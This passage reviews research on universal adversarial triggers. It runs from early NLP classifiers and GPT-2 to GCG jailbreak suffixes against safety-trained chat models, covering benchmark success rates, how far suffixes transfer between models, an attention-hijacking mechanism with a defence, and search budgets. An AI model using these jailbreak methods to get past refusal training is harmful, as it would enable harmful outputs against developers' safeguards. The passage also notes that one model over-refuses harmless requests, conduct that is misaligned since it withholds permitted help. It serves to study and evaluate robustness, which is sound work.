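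Word associations explain less for question answering than they did for inference. The "why" trigger did contain "because", the word most strongly associated with the position just before the answer to a "why" question. But the "who" trigger contained "how", which never occurs in the four words before an answer to a "who" question in the data. The researchers also built twenty triggers for each question type from strongly associated words, and the best of these did only slightly better than the target answer alone. The tests show that BiDAF relied on answer type and nearby words, but they don't explain why the search produced these particular triggers.

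The last target was the smallest version of GPT-2. Wallace and colleagues found a six-token trigger that made it produce racist text. They read 100 outputs and judged that 63 contained an explicitly racist statement. The trigger included a word for a racial group, but that word alone led to explicit racism in only 2 of 100 outputs. GPT-2 had no safety training, so the experiment doesn't show how hard it is to make a modern chat model produce similar text.

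### Triggers for tasks the attacker has never seen

In these experiments, the attacker knew the task and had data for it. In *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022) tested attacks that needed neither that knowledge nor the data. They studied classifiers that treat a task as a fill-in-the-blank question, as AutoPrompt did. To classify a film review, a developer might put "It was a ___ movie" in front of it and choose the label based on the word the model fills in. The developer first trains the model on a few examples, which in this study meant 16 per label for most tasks.

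Xu and colleagues searched for triggers on RoBERTa-large, a general-purpose model, before it was trained further as a classifier. They blanked out words in ordinary text and looked for triggers that made the model worse at restoring them. Then they built classifiers from the model for six tasks, with four fill-in-the-blank templates per task, and inserted the triggers into their inputs.

They counted an attack as successful if any one of three triggers turned a correct classification into a wrong one. Three attempts will succeed more often than one even if the triggers are useless, so they gave sets of three randomly chosen triggers the same opportunity. These are the success rates for five-word triggers, averaged over the four templates:

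| Task | Random words | Searched triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews | 17.7% | 36.0% |
| Fake news | 12.8% | 61.8% |
| Hate speech | 29.2% | 51.1% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 8.1% | 43.7% |
| Film reviews (SST) | 33.0% | 62.6% |
| News topics | 5.6% | 43.9% |

The searched triggers averaged 49.9% and the random ones 17.7%, so random words achieved about a third as much. The 32-point difference is a substantial effect for an attacker who had never seen the tasks. But the results depended heavily on the template. On news topics, the average was 43.9% with a spread of 38.3 points, so the same triggers must have had little effect with some templates and a large effect with others.

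Many of the triggers look like leftover text from web pages, such as "Email Cancel Send". Xu and colleagues think that RoBERTa's training text still contained bits of menus and code, and that the model learned spurious associations with them. The triggers didn't work on classifiers built in the conventional way, with a new output layer in place of the fill-in-the-blank question. That fits their explanation, because the prompt-based classifiers still depend on RoBERTa's original ability to predict missing words, which the search for triggers targeted.

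### Training a classifier against triggers

If triggers exploit associations in the training data, changing the data should help. Arockiaraj and colleagues tried this on a sentiment classifier. They trained it, then for 100 rounds they searched for new triggers against it, put those triggers in front of training reviews and trained it again.

By the end of training, accuracy on negative reviews under attack had risen to 48%, from 12% according to the paper's abstract or 3% according to its table of training results. The improvement is large in either case, and accuracy on reviews without a trigger also rose slightly, from 82.5% to 83.9%. Still, the trained model under attack did slightly worse than random guessing, which would label half of the negative reviews correctly.

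The best result came from training only on reviews with triggers attached. When the researchers also included the original reviews, accuracy under attack reached only 0.33. They concluded that the weakness probably came from the dataset, not the model. This agrees with what Wallace and colleagues found for inference, but the experiment is weak evidence for that conclusion. The researchers noticed considerable randomness in their training runs, and every trigger was at the start of the review. The classifier may have learned to give less weight to the first few words, which would help little against a trigger at the end.

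The trigger "irredeemably disgusting garbage" failed to flip several positive reviews that admit a fault and then praise the film, such as one that begins "hardly a masterpiece, but". Arockiaraj and colleagues suspect that the classifier gives more weight to what follows a "but". If so, the trigger would count as part of the complaint before the "but" and carry less weight. They list only five such reviews, so this explanation is a hypothesis that still needs testing.

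### Irrelevant sentences and reasoning models

In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) tested whether reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, can ignore an irrelevant sentence added to a math problem. Searching for triggers directly on a reasoning model is slow and expensive, so they searched on DeepSeek V3, a cheaper model, and then tried the triggers they found on DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from the same company.

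Another language model, GPT-4o, searched for triggers by adding text before or after a problem and revising it up to 20 times, stopping if V3 gave a wrong answer. This worked on 574 of the 1,618 problems V3 had originally answered correctly, and 114 of the altered problems also misled R1. The researchers checked those by hand and found that only about 60% kept their original meaning. In the rest, the added text had changed the problem, so a different answer was not necessarily a mistake.

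The researchers picked three of the successful additions that could follow any problem: advice about saving money, a fact about how much cats sleep, and a question suggesting a particular number as the answer. They tested these on 225 problems. According to the first version of the paper, from March 2025, R1's error rate was 1.5% without triggers and 4.5% with them. The abstract calls this an increase of more than 300%, but a tripling is an increase of 200%.

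A bigger difficulty is that the 4.5% counts a problem as a failure if any of the three triggers led to a wrong answer. Suppose that the triggers had no effect at all and that R1 made random errors on 1.5% of its attempts. The chance of at least one error in three attempts would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.015)^3 \approx 0.044$$

or 4.4%, almost exactly what Rajeev and colleagues observed. The same holds for a smaller model trained on R1's outputs. Its error rate without a trigger was about 2.8%, which would give 8.2% over three attempts, and the combined rate with the triggers was 8.0%.

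This doesn't prove that the triggers were useless, because the calculation assumes that errors are independent. A model probably makes most of its errors on the same few hard problems. If so, three ordinary attempts would produce a failure on fewer than 4.4% of problems. The results for single triggers don't depend on this assumption. Individually, the triggers multiplied R1's error rate by 1.7, 1.0 and 2.0, but doubling a rate of 1.5% on 225 problems means going from three or four errors to about seven. If the paper gives these figures in the same order as the triggers, the 1.0 belongs to the sentence about cats, and that sentence had no effect on R1's accuracy.

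The 2.0 would then belong to the question suggesting a number, which isn't really irrelevant text. In one example, R1 answered 61 to a geometry problem. When the trigger suggested a number around 175, R1 wrote about 16,000 tokens instead of 2,300, ran into contradictions and settled on 175 because the problem had suggested it. That looks more like deferring to a hint than being distracted.

The triggers also seemed to make responses longer. With a trigger, 28.0% of R1's responses and 26.4% of those from OpenAI's o1 were more than one and a half times as long as the response to the original problem. However, a reasoning model's responses vary in length even on the same problem, and Rajeev and colleagues don't report how often repeated runs without a trigger differ this much. The evidence that irrelevant sentences confuse reasoning models is therefore weaker than the paper's headline figures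 suggest, and the models tested date from late 2024 and early 2025.

### A commercial model in 2026

In at least one recent system, a string found on a few inputs can still overturn correct decisions on many others, although the particular weaknesses of BiDAF or RoBERTa may have disappeared with those models. Liu, Wang and Xiao (2026), in *FlipJev*, tested Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe. A developer gives Jev a question with a set of possible answers, and it returns a probability for each answer rather than writing text, so the same model can sort patents by field or news stories by topic.

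Liu and colleagues had no access to Jev's weights and searched using only the probabilities it returned. They used nine document datasets, ranging from news stories to court decisions. For each dataset, they found a suffix using 10 documents, then added it unchanged to 24 or 30 documents not used in the search. The suffixes flipped Jev's decision on 114 of these 264 documents, or 43% (95% confidence interval 37% to 49%). Jev's decision didn't flip on any of the 264 when the researchers added nothing or a neutral note.

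They had selected documents on which Jev was correct and confident, so it isn't surprising that nothing flipped without a suffix. The neutral note is the more useful control because it shows that the suffixes didn't work merely by adding text. The selection also means that 43% is not the share of all documents that the suffixes would flip. To keep suffixes from changing the correct label, Liu and colleagues banned any word that named the subject of the question. For example, a suffix for deciding whether a story was about sport could not mention sport or teams.

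Success rates varied widely between datasets. The suffixes flipped 67% of patents but only 10% of news stories and 10% of scientific abstracts. The confidence interval treats the 264 documents as a single sample, although they test only nine suffixes, so it understates the uncertainty about how well the same search would work on a tenth dataset.

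## How well does one trigger work across many requests to a safety-trained chat model?

Developers train chat models to refuse certain requests, such as for help with a crime. A universal trigger for such a model would be a single suffix that makes it comply with almost any request it would otherwise refuse. In 2023, Zou and colleagues showed that one suffix could do this on the model used to find it. Later work has shown that some suffixes work on far more requests than others.

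### AdvBench and the results of 2023

Existing benchmarks for attacks on language models covered tasks such as sentiment analysis, so Zou and colleagues wrote their own, called AdvBench. Half of it is 500 harmful strings, each 3 to 44 tokens long, which the attacker must make the model output exactly. The other half is 500 harmful instructions on subjects such as cybercrime, discrimination and misinformation. An attack on an instruction succeeds if the model makes a reasonable attempt to follow it, even if the answer is wrong. This half tests universality, since the attacker seeks a single suffix that works on as many instructions as possible.

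The researchers used 25 of the instructions to search for one 20-token suffix, then added it, unchanged, to 100 instructions not used in the search. They did this on two open chat models, with GCG and three older search methods: AutoPrompt and two soft-token searches, GBDA and PEZ.

| Search method | Vicuna-7B, 25 search requests | Vicuna-7B, 100 new requests | Llama-2-7B-Chat, 25 search requests | Llama-2-7B-Chat, 100 new requests |
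|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 100% | 98% | 88% | 84% |
| AutoPrompt | 96% | 98% | 36% | 35% |
| GBDA | 4% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| PEZ | 4% | 3% | 0% | 1% |

The suffixes worked at almost the same rate on new requests as on the 25 used in the search, so they were not just fitted to those 25. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the GCG suffix worked on 22 of the 25 search requests and 84 of the 100 new ones. If the new requests are a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate on new requests is about 76% to 90%.

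The table doesn't give success rates without a suffix, which are needed to calculate ΔASR. But the failed GBDA and PEZ searches provide a rough control. They also produced 20-token suffixes, which worked on at most 6% of requests. Adding 20 unusual tokens to a harmful request is therefore not enough on its own to make the models comply.

The new requests came from the same collection as the search requests and covered the same themes, so the test shows how well a suffix generalises within AdvBench. It is weaker evidence about requests that are longer or come with background material. Duplicates could also make the test easier than it looks, if any of the 100 new requests are near-copies of search requests. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) complain in *JailbreakBench* that many datasets of harmful requests contain duplicated entries.

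More surprisingly, the shared suffix did better on Llama-2-7B-Chat than suffixes optimized for individual requests. When Zou and colleagues ran GCG separately for each of 100 requests, it succeeded on only 56%. In principle, an attack on a single request should be easier, and the separate searches also used more computation in total. Each search checked 512 candidates at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 candidates, so the 100 searches took 25.6 million model evaluations. The joint search needed at most 25 × 256,000 = 6.4 million.

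Many of the separate searches must therefore have missed a suffix that would have worked. Requiring a suffix to work on many requests may have kept the search from getting stuck, but it doesn't help every method. On the same model, AutoPrompt did worse with a shared suffix, succeeding on 35% of new requests compared with 45% for separate suffixes.

These results are dated, since both models are from 2023 and a developer today would not treat either as an example of good safety training. Each figure describes a single suffix, so we can't tell from the table whether another run of the same search would have found a suffix that works about as well.

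### One suffix is one draw

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, measured how much suffixes vary. They used GCG to optimise 1,200 suffixes for Gemma2-2B, a small chat model from Google, each on a single AdvBench request. They then tried every suffix on 741 harmful requests, for a total of nearly 900,000 prompts. Of these requests, 520 came from AdvBench and 221 from StrongREJECT, a dataset with more specific and difficult requests.

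A classifier graded the harmfulness of each response from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted a grade of 0.65 or more as a success. They define a suffix's universality as the share of the 741 requests on which it succeeds. The search for each suffix used only one request, so almost all of the 741 played no part in finding it.

Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests (about 15). The strongest worked on 20% to 60%. The search did not select suffixes for working on more than one request, so some universality can arise by accident.

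Ben-Tov and colleagues took the 1,200 suffixes from 300 searches, including suffixes from intermediate steps partly to make the collection more varied. The suffixes are therefore not all independent results, and some of the weak ones may come from unfinished searches. This makes the exact shape of the distribution uninformative, but its width is hard to dismiss because even a finished search isn't guaranteed to produce one of the strongest suffixes.

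A tester who runs a single search and reports its success rate is reporting one draw from this distribution. More test requests don't solve the problem. If a suffix works on 40% of 741 requests, the sampling error on that figure is only about 3.5 percentage points either way, but the next search could still produce a suffix that works on 5%. Running more searches does help. Suppose that one search in ten yields a suffix that works on at least 30% of requests. A tester who runs one search has a 10% chance of finding such a suffix, and a tester who runs twenty has a chance of

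$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88$$

or 88%. The figures from 2023 have the same limitation. The 84% on Llama-2-7B-Chat proves that a suffix with that reach exists, but it doesn't tell us how often GCG finds one.

### Why some suffixes work on more requests

Ben-Tov and colleagues also looked inside the model for a difference between the strong suffixes and the weak ones. Their explanation depends on the chat template, a set of fixed tokens that the software wraps around the user's message to mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends. The last few template tokens come after the suffix and immediately before the model's answer.

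The model processes its input in layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention passes information to each token from the tokens before it. Information can move between tokens only through attention, so any effect a suffix has on the answer must follow some path of attention. Ben-Tov and colleagues tried to find that path.

In their main experiment, they took 1,000 successful attacks and blocked attention from the suffix to one group of later tokens at a time, in every layer, then checked whether the attack still worked. When they blocked the path from the suffix to the last template tokens, the attacks consistently failed and the model refused. Blocking other paths, such as the one from the suffix to the opening words of the answer, caused failures only occasionally.

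The template tokens must carry more than an instruction to say "Sure". GCG searches for suffixes that make the model begin by agreeing, so the knockout might have worked just by removing that opening, after which the model would naturally refuse. But when the researchers forced the answer to begin with an affirmative phrase, the knockout still defeated more than 60% of the attacks for most suffixes.

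Ben-Tov and colleagues also tested the same path in the other direction with a patching experiment. They formed 300 pairs of prompts, each pair combining one request with a suffix that worked and a suffix that didn't. As the model processed the failed prompt, they replaced its attention output at the last template tokens with the output from the successful prompt. In most pairs, the failed attack then succeeded. Because the two prompts differed only in their suffixes, the effect must have come from the successful suffix. Extending the replacement to the first few tokens of the answer helped slightly more.

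These experiments show where a suffix acts, but not why some suffixes work on more requests than others. For that, Ben-Tov and colleagues measured how much of what the last template token receives comes from the suffix. Let $Y$ be the total that attention adds to this token in a given layer, written as a list of numbers, and let $Y_T$ be the part that comes from a group of tokens $T$. The dominance of that group is

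$$D_T = \frac{\langle Y_T, Y \rangle}{\|Y\|^2}$$

The numerator is a dot product, which is large when the group's contribution is large and points in the same direction as the total. The groups' scores add up to 1. For example, if the suffix contributes (3, 1) and the request contributes (1, −1), the total is (4, 0), so the suffix has a dominance of 12/16 = 0.75 and the request has 4/16 = 0.25.

The researchers compared GCG suffixes with five other kinds of added text, including random words, formatting instructions and hand-written demands that the model comply. Averaged over the upper half of the layers, the GCG suffixes contributed more than 1.5 times as much as the other kinds. The harmful request's contribution shrank and in some layers almost disappeared. Successful attacks generally combined a dominant suffix with a heavily suppressed request.

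A model can answer a request that it has almost stopped attending to, possibly because the last template tokens largely determine whether it refuses, while the answer tokens can still draw on the request directly. Suppressing the request in the template tokens would then weaken the refusal without preventing an answer. The knockout and patching results are consistent with this explanation but don't test it.

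Ben-Tov and colleagues compared the average dominance of 350 suffixes with their universality. More universal suffixes tended to be more dominant, and the most universal ones were consistently very dominant. The rank correlation was 0.55 in the layer where the two were most closely related, on a scale where 1 would mean that both measures rank the suffixes identically and 0 would mean no relationship. On another small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the correlation was 0.62 for 100 suffixes.

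The pattern held even among attacks that the model refused, so dominance is not just a by-product of compliance. But a correlation of 0.55 leaves much of the variation unexplained. Dominance seems necessary for a suffix to be very universal, but it isn't sufficient.

If dominance causes the attacks to succeed, reducing it should make them fail. Ben-Tov and colleagues tested this with a defence that needs no further training. A defender doesn't know where a suffix begins, or whether there is one, so the defence considers every contribution from the user's message to the last template tokens. It picks the 1% with the highest attention scores and shrinks them to a tenth of their size.

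On 1,500 attack prompts per model, the success rate fell from 60% to 9.3% on Gemma2-2B, 16.3% on Qwen2.5-1.5B and 23.7% on Llama-3.1-8B. These are 2.5- to 6.4-fold reductions, smaller than the reduction of up to 10-fold claimed in the paper's text. Scores fell by at most about one percentage point on a general knowledge test and by one to two points on a measure of helpfulness.

The researchers built the set so that 60% of the prompts were known successes, so the starting rate of 60% doesn't estimate how often GCG works. All the suffixes predate the defence, so the results don't show how well the defence would work against a search designed to get around it. But the experiment supports the proposed mechanism, since the defence targets only the path that the knockout identified.

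### HarmBench and JailbreakBench

Soon after GCG appeared, researchers began to include it in standard test suites. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) created *HarmBench* because almost every paper tested attacks differently, and they found at least nine evaluation setups in earlier work. They also found that one neglected setting, the maximum length of the model's response, could change the measured success rate by up to 30%. HarmBench fixes it at 512 tokens.

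The benchmark contains 510 harmful requests. Of these, 110 include an image, another 100 ask for copyrighted text, and another 100 come with a background passage that makes the request more specific. The requests with background passages are a useful addition because attacks succeeded considerably more often on them than on standard requests like those in AdvBench. A classifier decides whether the model attempted to comply, except for copyrighted text, where a program checks whether the text appears in the output. Mazeika and colleagues used this setup to compare 18 attacks on 33 models, and found that none of the attacks worked well on every model, though each model was vulnerable to at least one.

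HarmBench, which *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) still describes as a standardised benchmark, scores each request by the share of attack prompts written for it that succeed. An attacker can write different prompts for every request, so the score does not usually measure universality. Plain GCG, one of the attacks, produces a new suffix for each request. GCG (Multi) optimises a suffix on several requests at once, which makes it the relevant variant for readers interested in universal suffixes. GCG (Transfer) is aimed at success on other models.

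HarmBench also divides its requests into 100 for development and 410 for testing, and Mazeika and colleagues forbid attackers from tuning their methods on the test requests. This division would suit a test of a universal suffix well, because a tester could search for the suffix on the development requests and measure how well it works on the test requests, as Zou and colleagues did on a smaller scale.

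JailbreakBench, by Chao and colleagues, is a smaller benchmark of 100 harmful requests in ten categories. Just over half are original, and the rest come from AdvBench, HarmBench and a related competition. Chao and colleagues publish the attack prompts so that others can check the results. They accept universal attacks as submissions, but their own GCG test optimises a separate suffix for each request. The attack succeeded on 80% of requests to Vicuna-13B and 3% to Llama-2-7B-Chat.

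Only one of the four initial attacks uses the same text for every request. It is a hand-written template, the most popular on a website that collected jailbreaks. It succeeded on 90% of requests to Vicuna-13B, a higher success rate than that of 100 individually optimised suffixes, but it never succeeded on Llama-2-7B-Chat or two OpenAI models.

The two benchmarks make it possible to compare several GCG results on Llama-2-7B-Chat:

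| Test | Suffix | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | One for all requests | 84% |
| AdvBench | One per request | 56% |
| HarmBench | One per request | 31.8% |
| JailbreakBench | One per request | 3% |

Every row uses the same model and basic search method. Chao and colleagues think their figure is lower mainly because their requests are harder and their judge, the language model Llama-3-70B, is stricter. Neither factor is related to the model's robustness. The shared suffix that Cakar and colleagues found for this model in a short GCG search scored 0% with both of their harm classifiers. The success rate for this model thus ranges from 0% to 84%, depending on the test.

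Llama-2-7B-Chat had the lowest figures, but another attack in JailbreakBench, which combines a shared template with a suffix adjusted to each request, succeeded on 90% of the same requests. Some of the model's resistance also came from refusing too much. Chao and colleagues wrote 100 harmless requests on the same topics as the harmful ones, and Llama-2-7B-Chat refused more than 60% of them, while Vicuna refused 9%.

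### Newer open models

Another test by Ben-Tov and colleagues gives the clearest evidence on universality in newer models, in this case three released in 2024. They ran ordinary GCG on ten requests, one at a time, with three random seeds. This produced 30 suffixes per model, which they then tested on other requests. On average, a suffix worked on 35% of requests to Qwen2.5-1.5B, 11% of requests to Gemma2-2B and 2% of requests to Llama-3.1-8B. The 2% is an average for a weak form of the attack, not a limit on what a suffix can do, because a search over many requests at once might well produce stronger suffixes.

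Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, tested GCG on models of very different sizes, up to OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which has 20 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). They used requests from AdvBench and a new set asking for harmful computer code, and had GPT-4o judge the responses. These are their average success rates over ten runs:

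| Model | AdvBench | Requests for harmful code |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 62.6% | 66.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 39.9% | 63.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4.0% | 12.3% |

Tan and colleagues appear to have optimised a separate suffix for each request, so these figures measure how well GCG works on individual requests, not how universal any suffix is. A search that usually fails on one request at a time is unlikely to find a suffix that works on many. But this inference calls for caution, because the shared suffix did better than the separate ones on Llama-2-7B-Chat.

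The researchers conclude that larger models are harder to attack, probably because the search has more trouble finding a good suffix. But the experiment can't separate the effect of size from other differences between the three models. They come from three companies with different methods of safety training, and GPT-OSS-20B also writes out its reasoning before it answers, which may make an agreeable opening a poor target for the search.

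Tan and colleagues also ran a small search. They checked 100 candidates at each of 200 steps, or 20,000 per run, about 8% of the number that Zou and colleagues used. A larger model may need a longer search, so testing every model with the same number of candidates could make larger ones look more robust than they are.

The higher rates for code show that the choice of requests can matter as much as the choice of model. Llama-3.2-1B looks much more robust than Qwen2.5-0.5B on AdvBench, with a gap of about 23 points, but the gap is less than 3 points on requests for harmful code. Tan and colleagues suggest that harmful intent is harder for models to recognise in a programming task. A test of how universal a suffix is should therefore include more than one kind of request.

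Cakar and colleagues compared model sizes more cleanly because they tested only one family, Google's Gemma 3. They reported that their soft-token search, with 500 steps, had success rates of 58% on the 1-billion-parameter model, 34% on the 4-billion model and 0% on the 12-billion model. They did not test the 27-billion model.

They counted a response as a success if it contained no refusal phrase, which tends to count too many successes. The smallest model in the family, with 270 million parameters, scored 100% only because the suffix made its responses incoherent, so they contained no refusals. The figures of 58% and 34% are therefore probably too high. The 0% is more credible for the suffixes tested, because every response contained a refusal phrase, but a different suffix might still work on the 12-billion-parameter model. Cakar and colleagues say they decided against longer searches on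 larger models because of safety concerns and limited computing power.

In an earlier and much broader comparison, Mazeika and colleagues found no correlation between size and robustness within six model families ranging from 7 to 70 billion parameters, although the families differed greatly from one another. They concluded that training data and methods matter far more than size. Most of the newer evidence for an effect of size comes from models below that range, and all of it comes from searches with limited budgets, so it is too early to say that size itself protects a model against universal suffixes.

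None of these studies reports optimising a single suffix on a current frontier chat model and testing it on that same model. The largest model on which Cakar and colleagues report any success is Llama-2-7B-Chat, from 2023, although they write that they "demonstrate success on frontier models". A gradient search requires a model's weights, which the companies with the strongest models mostly keep private, so usually only the developer could run the test that Zou and colleagues ran on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Outside researchers have to search on an open model and then try the suffix on the closed one.

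## Does a trigger found on one model work on others?

A trigger found on one model sometimes works on others. Researchers have seen this since the first tests in 2019, but the success rate on a new model can range from zero to well above the rate on the source model. The rate depends a lot on which model the trigger came from and which model it is tried on.

### Classifiers and question answering

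The inference triggers of Wallace and colleagues cut accuracy on entailment pairs to almost zero even on a model that was not used to find them. That model used ELMo, which represents each word according to its context.

This result is less surprising given that the held-out model had the same basic architecture as one of the source models and all three were trained on the same dataset. They had probably learned the same associations between words and labels. Wallace and colleagues suggested that future research look for triggers that work on models trained on different data.

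Triggers transferred less consistently in question answering, where word associations explain less of their success. The researchers searched for triggers on BiDAF and tested them on three other models: QANet, which has a different architecture, a version of BiDAF that uses ELMo, and one that reads words character by character. The "where" trigger worked on 46.7% of questions with BiDAF but on 5.9% to 9.4% with the others. But the "why" trigger did better on the ELMo version (49.7%) than on BiDAF (31.6%).

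To make the triggers less specific to one model, Wallace and colleagues trained a second BiDAF with a different random seed and searched for triggers using both models at once. The trigger for "why" questions stayed the same. For the other three question types, the average success rate on the three new models rose from 15% to 21%, while the rate on BiDAF fell from 46% to 39%. Part of what makes a trigger effective must therefore be specific to one trained copy of a model.

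Deleting any token from a trigger made it less effective on BiDAF, but shortening a "why" trigger raised its success rate on the ELMo version from 49.7% to 72.9% of questions. The researchers chose which tokens to delete by querying the ELMo version, so the 72.9% measures what an attacker can do with black-box access to the target, and the 49.7% is the better measure of transfer.

The GPT-2 trigger also worked on a version of GPT-2 about three times as large. With the trigger, the larger version produced explicitly racist text 58% of the time, compared with 63% for the version used in the search.

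Song and colleagues tested whether their natural-sounding triggers would transfer between different kinds of sentiment classifier. They found triggers on an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time, and tested them on BERT, a model pre-trained on a lot of general text. BERT's accuracy fell by 14 points on positive reviews and 51 points on negative ones. Triggers found on BERT cut the LSTM's accuracy by 41 points on positive reviews and 25 on negative ones. Triggers also transferred between LSTMs trained on two different sets of film reviews, with drops of 18 to 34 points.

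Some of this transfer may come from what the phrases mean. Although the search excluded sentiment words, the best eight-word trigger for getting positive reviews classified as negative describes an accident. Any competent classifier might associate an accident with a negative review, so the trigger could work on several models even if they don't share a flaw.

### Commercial chat models in 2023

Interest in transfer grew when Zou and colleagues reported that suffixes found on small open models worked on ChatGPT and its competitors. They ran GCG on 25 requests with several source models at once. Two runs used the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna and produced one suffix each. Another run added two sizes of Guanaco, another open chat model. They then tested the suffixes on new models, using 388 requests that were not part of the search.

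| Added text | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Instruction to start with "Sure, here's" | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Better of two suffixes from Vicuna | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| One suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Three suffixes joined together | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
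| Success by any of these suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The row for one suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco is the cleanest test of a universal trigger, because it covers a single string from a single run. The ΔASR of that suffix is 45.6 points on GPT-3.5, 21.1 on GPT-4 and 1.8 on Claude 2. The last row counts a request as a success if any of four suffixes worked, including the joined one, so no single trigger achieved 86.6%. The paper's running text gives different figures for this last row, 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4.

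The figures for PaLM-2, a Google model, are hard to compare with the others. Its outputs varied between attempts, so the researchers checked eight outputs for each prompt and counted a success if any of them complied.

The best suffix for one target was often not the best for another. Adding Guanaco to the search raised the success rate on Claude 1 from 2.6% to 37.6% but lowered it on GPT-4. Joining three suffixes greatly raised the success rate on GPT-3.5 but lowered it on GPT-4, which more often failed to interpret the long prompt and replied with a request for clarification.

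Claude 2's low rate may be partly due to a filter outside the model. Zou and colleagues noticed that Claude's chat interface seemed to filter prompts before the model processed them.

### Overfitting to the source models

A longer search did not always produce a suffix that transferred better. In the run on Vicuna and Guanaco, the loss on these source models fell steeply during the first half of the search and only slightly after that. Success on the commercial models also rose during the first half, but then declined. Zou and colleagues regard this as a sign of overfitting, meaning that the search had begun fitting the suffix to quirks of the source models that other models don't share.

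Testers normally pick the suffix with the lowest loss on the source models, as Zou and colleagues did. A suffix from an earlier optimization step might transfer better, but testers can't identify it without trying several on the target model. If they do that, the test no longer measures how well a trigger works on a model the attacker has never queried.

The choice of source model matters too. Vicuna's developers trained it on responses from ChatGPT, and earlier research on image classifiers found that attacks transfer more easily between a model and an imitation of it. Zou and colleagues suggest that this is why their suffixes worked so well on GPT-3.5. If they are right, the low success rate on Claude 2 is weak evidence that it is robust, because none of the source models was an imitation of it. They proposed testing this by building similar imitations of Claude and GPT-4.

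One of their results gives some support for this. Suffixes found on LLaMA models fine-tuned on Claude's outputs had a higher average success rate across a group of commercial models than suffixes from the other sources they tried. But we can't tell from an average over several targets whether imitating Claude helps against Claude in particular.

### Thirteen open models

Meade and colleagues tested transfer on 13 open models. They gave little weight to commercial models because their owners may filter inputs or patch the model without announcing it. They used the same source models as Zou and colleagues, in three sets: Vicuna-7B alone, both sizes of Vicuna, and both sizes of Vicuna and Guanaco. For each set, they ran GCG three times and reported the mean ΔASR of the three triggers.

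The 25 test requests came from a subset of AdvBench that other researchers had selected for variety. The full dataset is less varied, with 25 requests that contain the word "bomb". Llama-Guard, an open model, labeled the responses as harmful or harmless.

The researchers searched for triggers and tested them on the same 25 requests. This favours the attacker, because the triggers had to work on a new model but not on new requests. The triggers still failed on many of the models. Triggers from two of the three source sets had some success on MPT-7B-Chat, and triggers found only on Vicuna had some success on Guanaco-7B. The mean ΔASR was zero on Gemma-7B, Llama2-7B-Chat and Starling-7B-β.

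A test on 25 requests can easily miss a small effect. Suppose that three triggers each work on 1.8% of requests, as one suffix did on Claude 2. If successes are independent, the chance that all three score zero on 25 requests is

$$(1 - 0.018)^{75} \approx 0.26$$

or about one in four. The zeros rule out anything like the 47.4% on GPT-3.5, but they don't prove that the triggers never work.

Meade and colleagues also searched for triggers on the models that had resisted, using nine source sets of Gemma, Llama 2 and Starling models. They again found no consistent transfer. Triggers didn't transfer in either direction even between Llama2-7B-Chat and Llama2-13B-Chat, two sizes of the same model.

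However, the failure to transfer from the larger model to the smaller one is weak evidence about whether effective triggers transfer, because these triggers barely worked on the larger model. Their average ΔASR on it was only 4.0 points. Two of the three triggers produced no harmful responses, even after a search of up to 24 hours, so the third must have worked on just 3 of the 25 requests.

### Preference optimisation and fine-tuning

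Meade and colleagues contrast two kinds of safety training. Fine-tuning on example responses teaches a model to imitate good answers, including refusals. Preference optimisation teaches a model to favour better responses by comparing them with worse ones. Its best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. The six Gemma, Llama 2 and Starling models had gone through preference optimisation, and the other seven had not.

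To test whether fine-tuning alone could make a model robust, the researchers fine-tuned the base version of Llama2-7B, which has no safety training, on three sets of examples. They also tested two existing models, Vicuna-7B and Koala-7B, and compared the results with Llama2-7B-Chat and Starling-7B-β. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses without any trigger, averaged over five sets of unsafe requests.

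| Model | Safety training | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B-Chat | Preference optimisation | 0.0% |
| Starling-7B-β | Preference optimisation | 1.0% |
| DistilLlama2-7B | Fine-tuning on responses from Llama2-7B-Chat | 0.2% |
| Saferpaca-7B | Fine-tuning on general instructions plus 2,000 safety examples | 2.1% |
| SelfAlign-7B | Fine-tuning on examples written by a base model under human guidelines | 4.8% |
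| Vicuna-7B | Fine-tuning on another model's responses | 12.0% |
| Koala-7B | Fine-tuning on another model's responses | 20.4% |

GCG found effective triggers within the first few steps when the researchers ran it directly on DistilLlama2-7B, Saferpaca-7B, SelfAlign-7B and Vicuna-7B. The two preference-optimised models took longer to attack, and the triggers worked less often and varied more from run to run. An ordinary safety test would nonetheless rate DistilLlama2-7B as safer than Starling-7B-β.

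Meade and colleagues tried triggers from 21 source sets on each model and reported the most successful set, which favors finding transfer. They still saw almost no transfer to Llama2-7B-Chat or Starling-7B-β, but a good deal to some of the fine-tuned models, including Koala-7B and Saferpaca-7B.

Triggers found on four of the fine-tuned models worked better on 25 new AdvBench requests than on the 25 used in the search. They also worked on requests for hate speech and on controversial topics, which the search had not covered. They worked less well on a dataset called Q-Harm, possibly in part because some of its questions are harmless, such as one about which country the Dutch inhabit.

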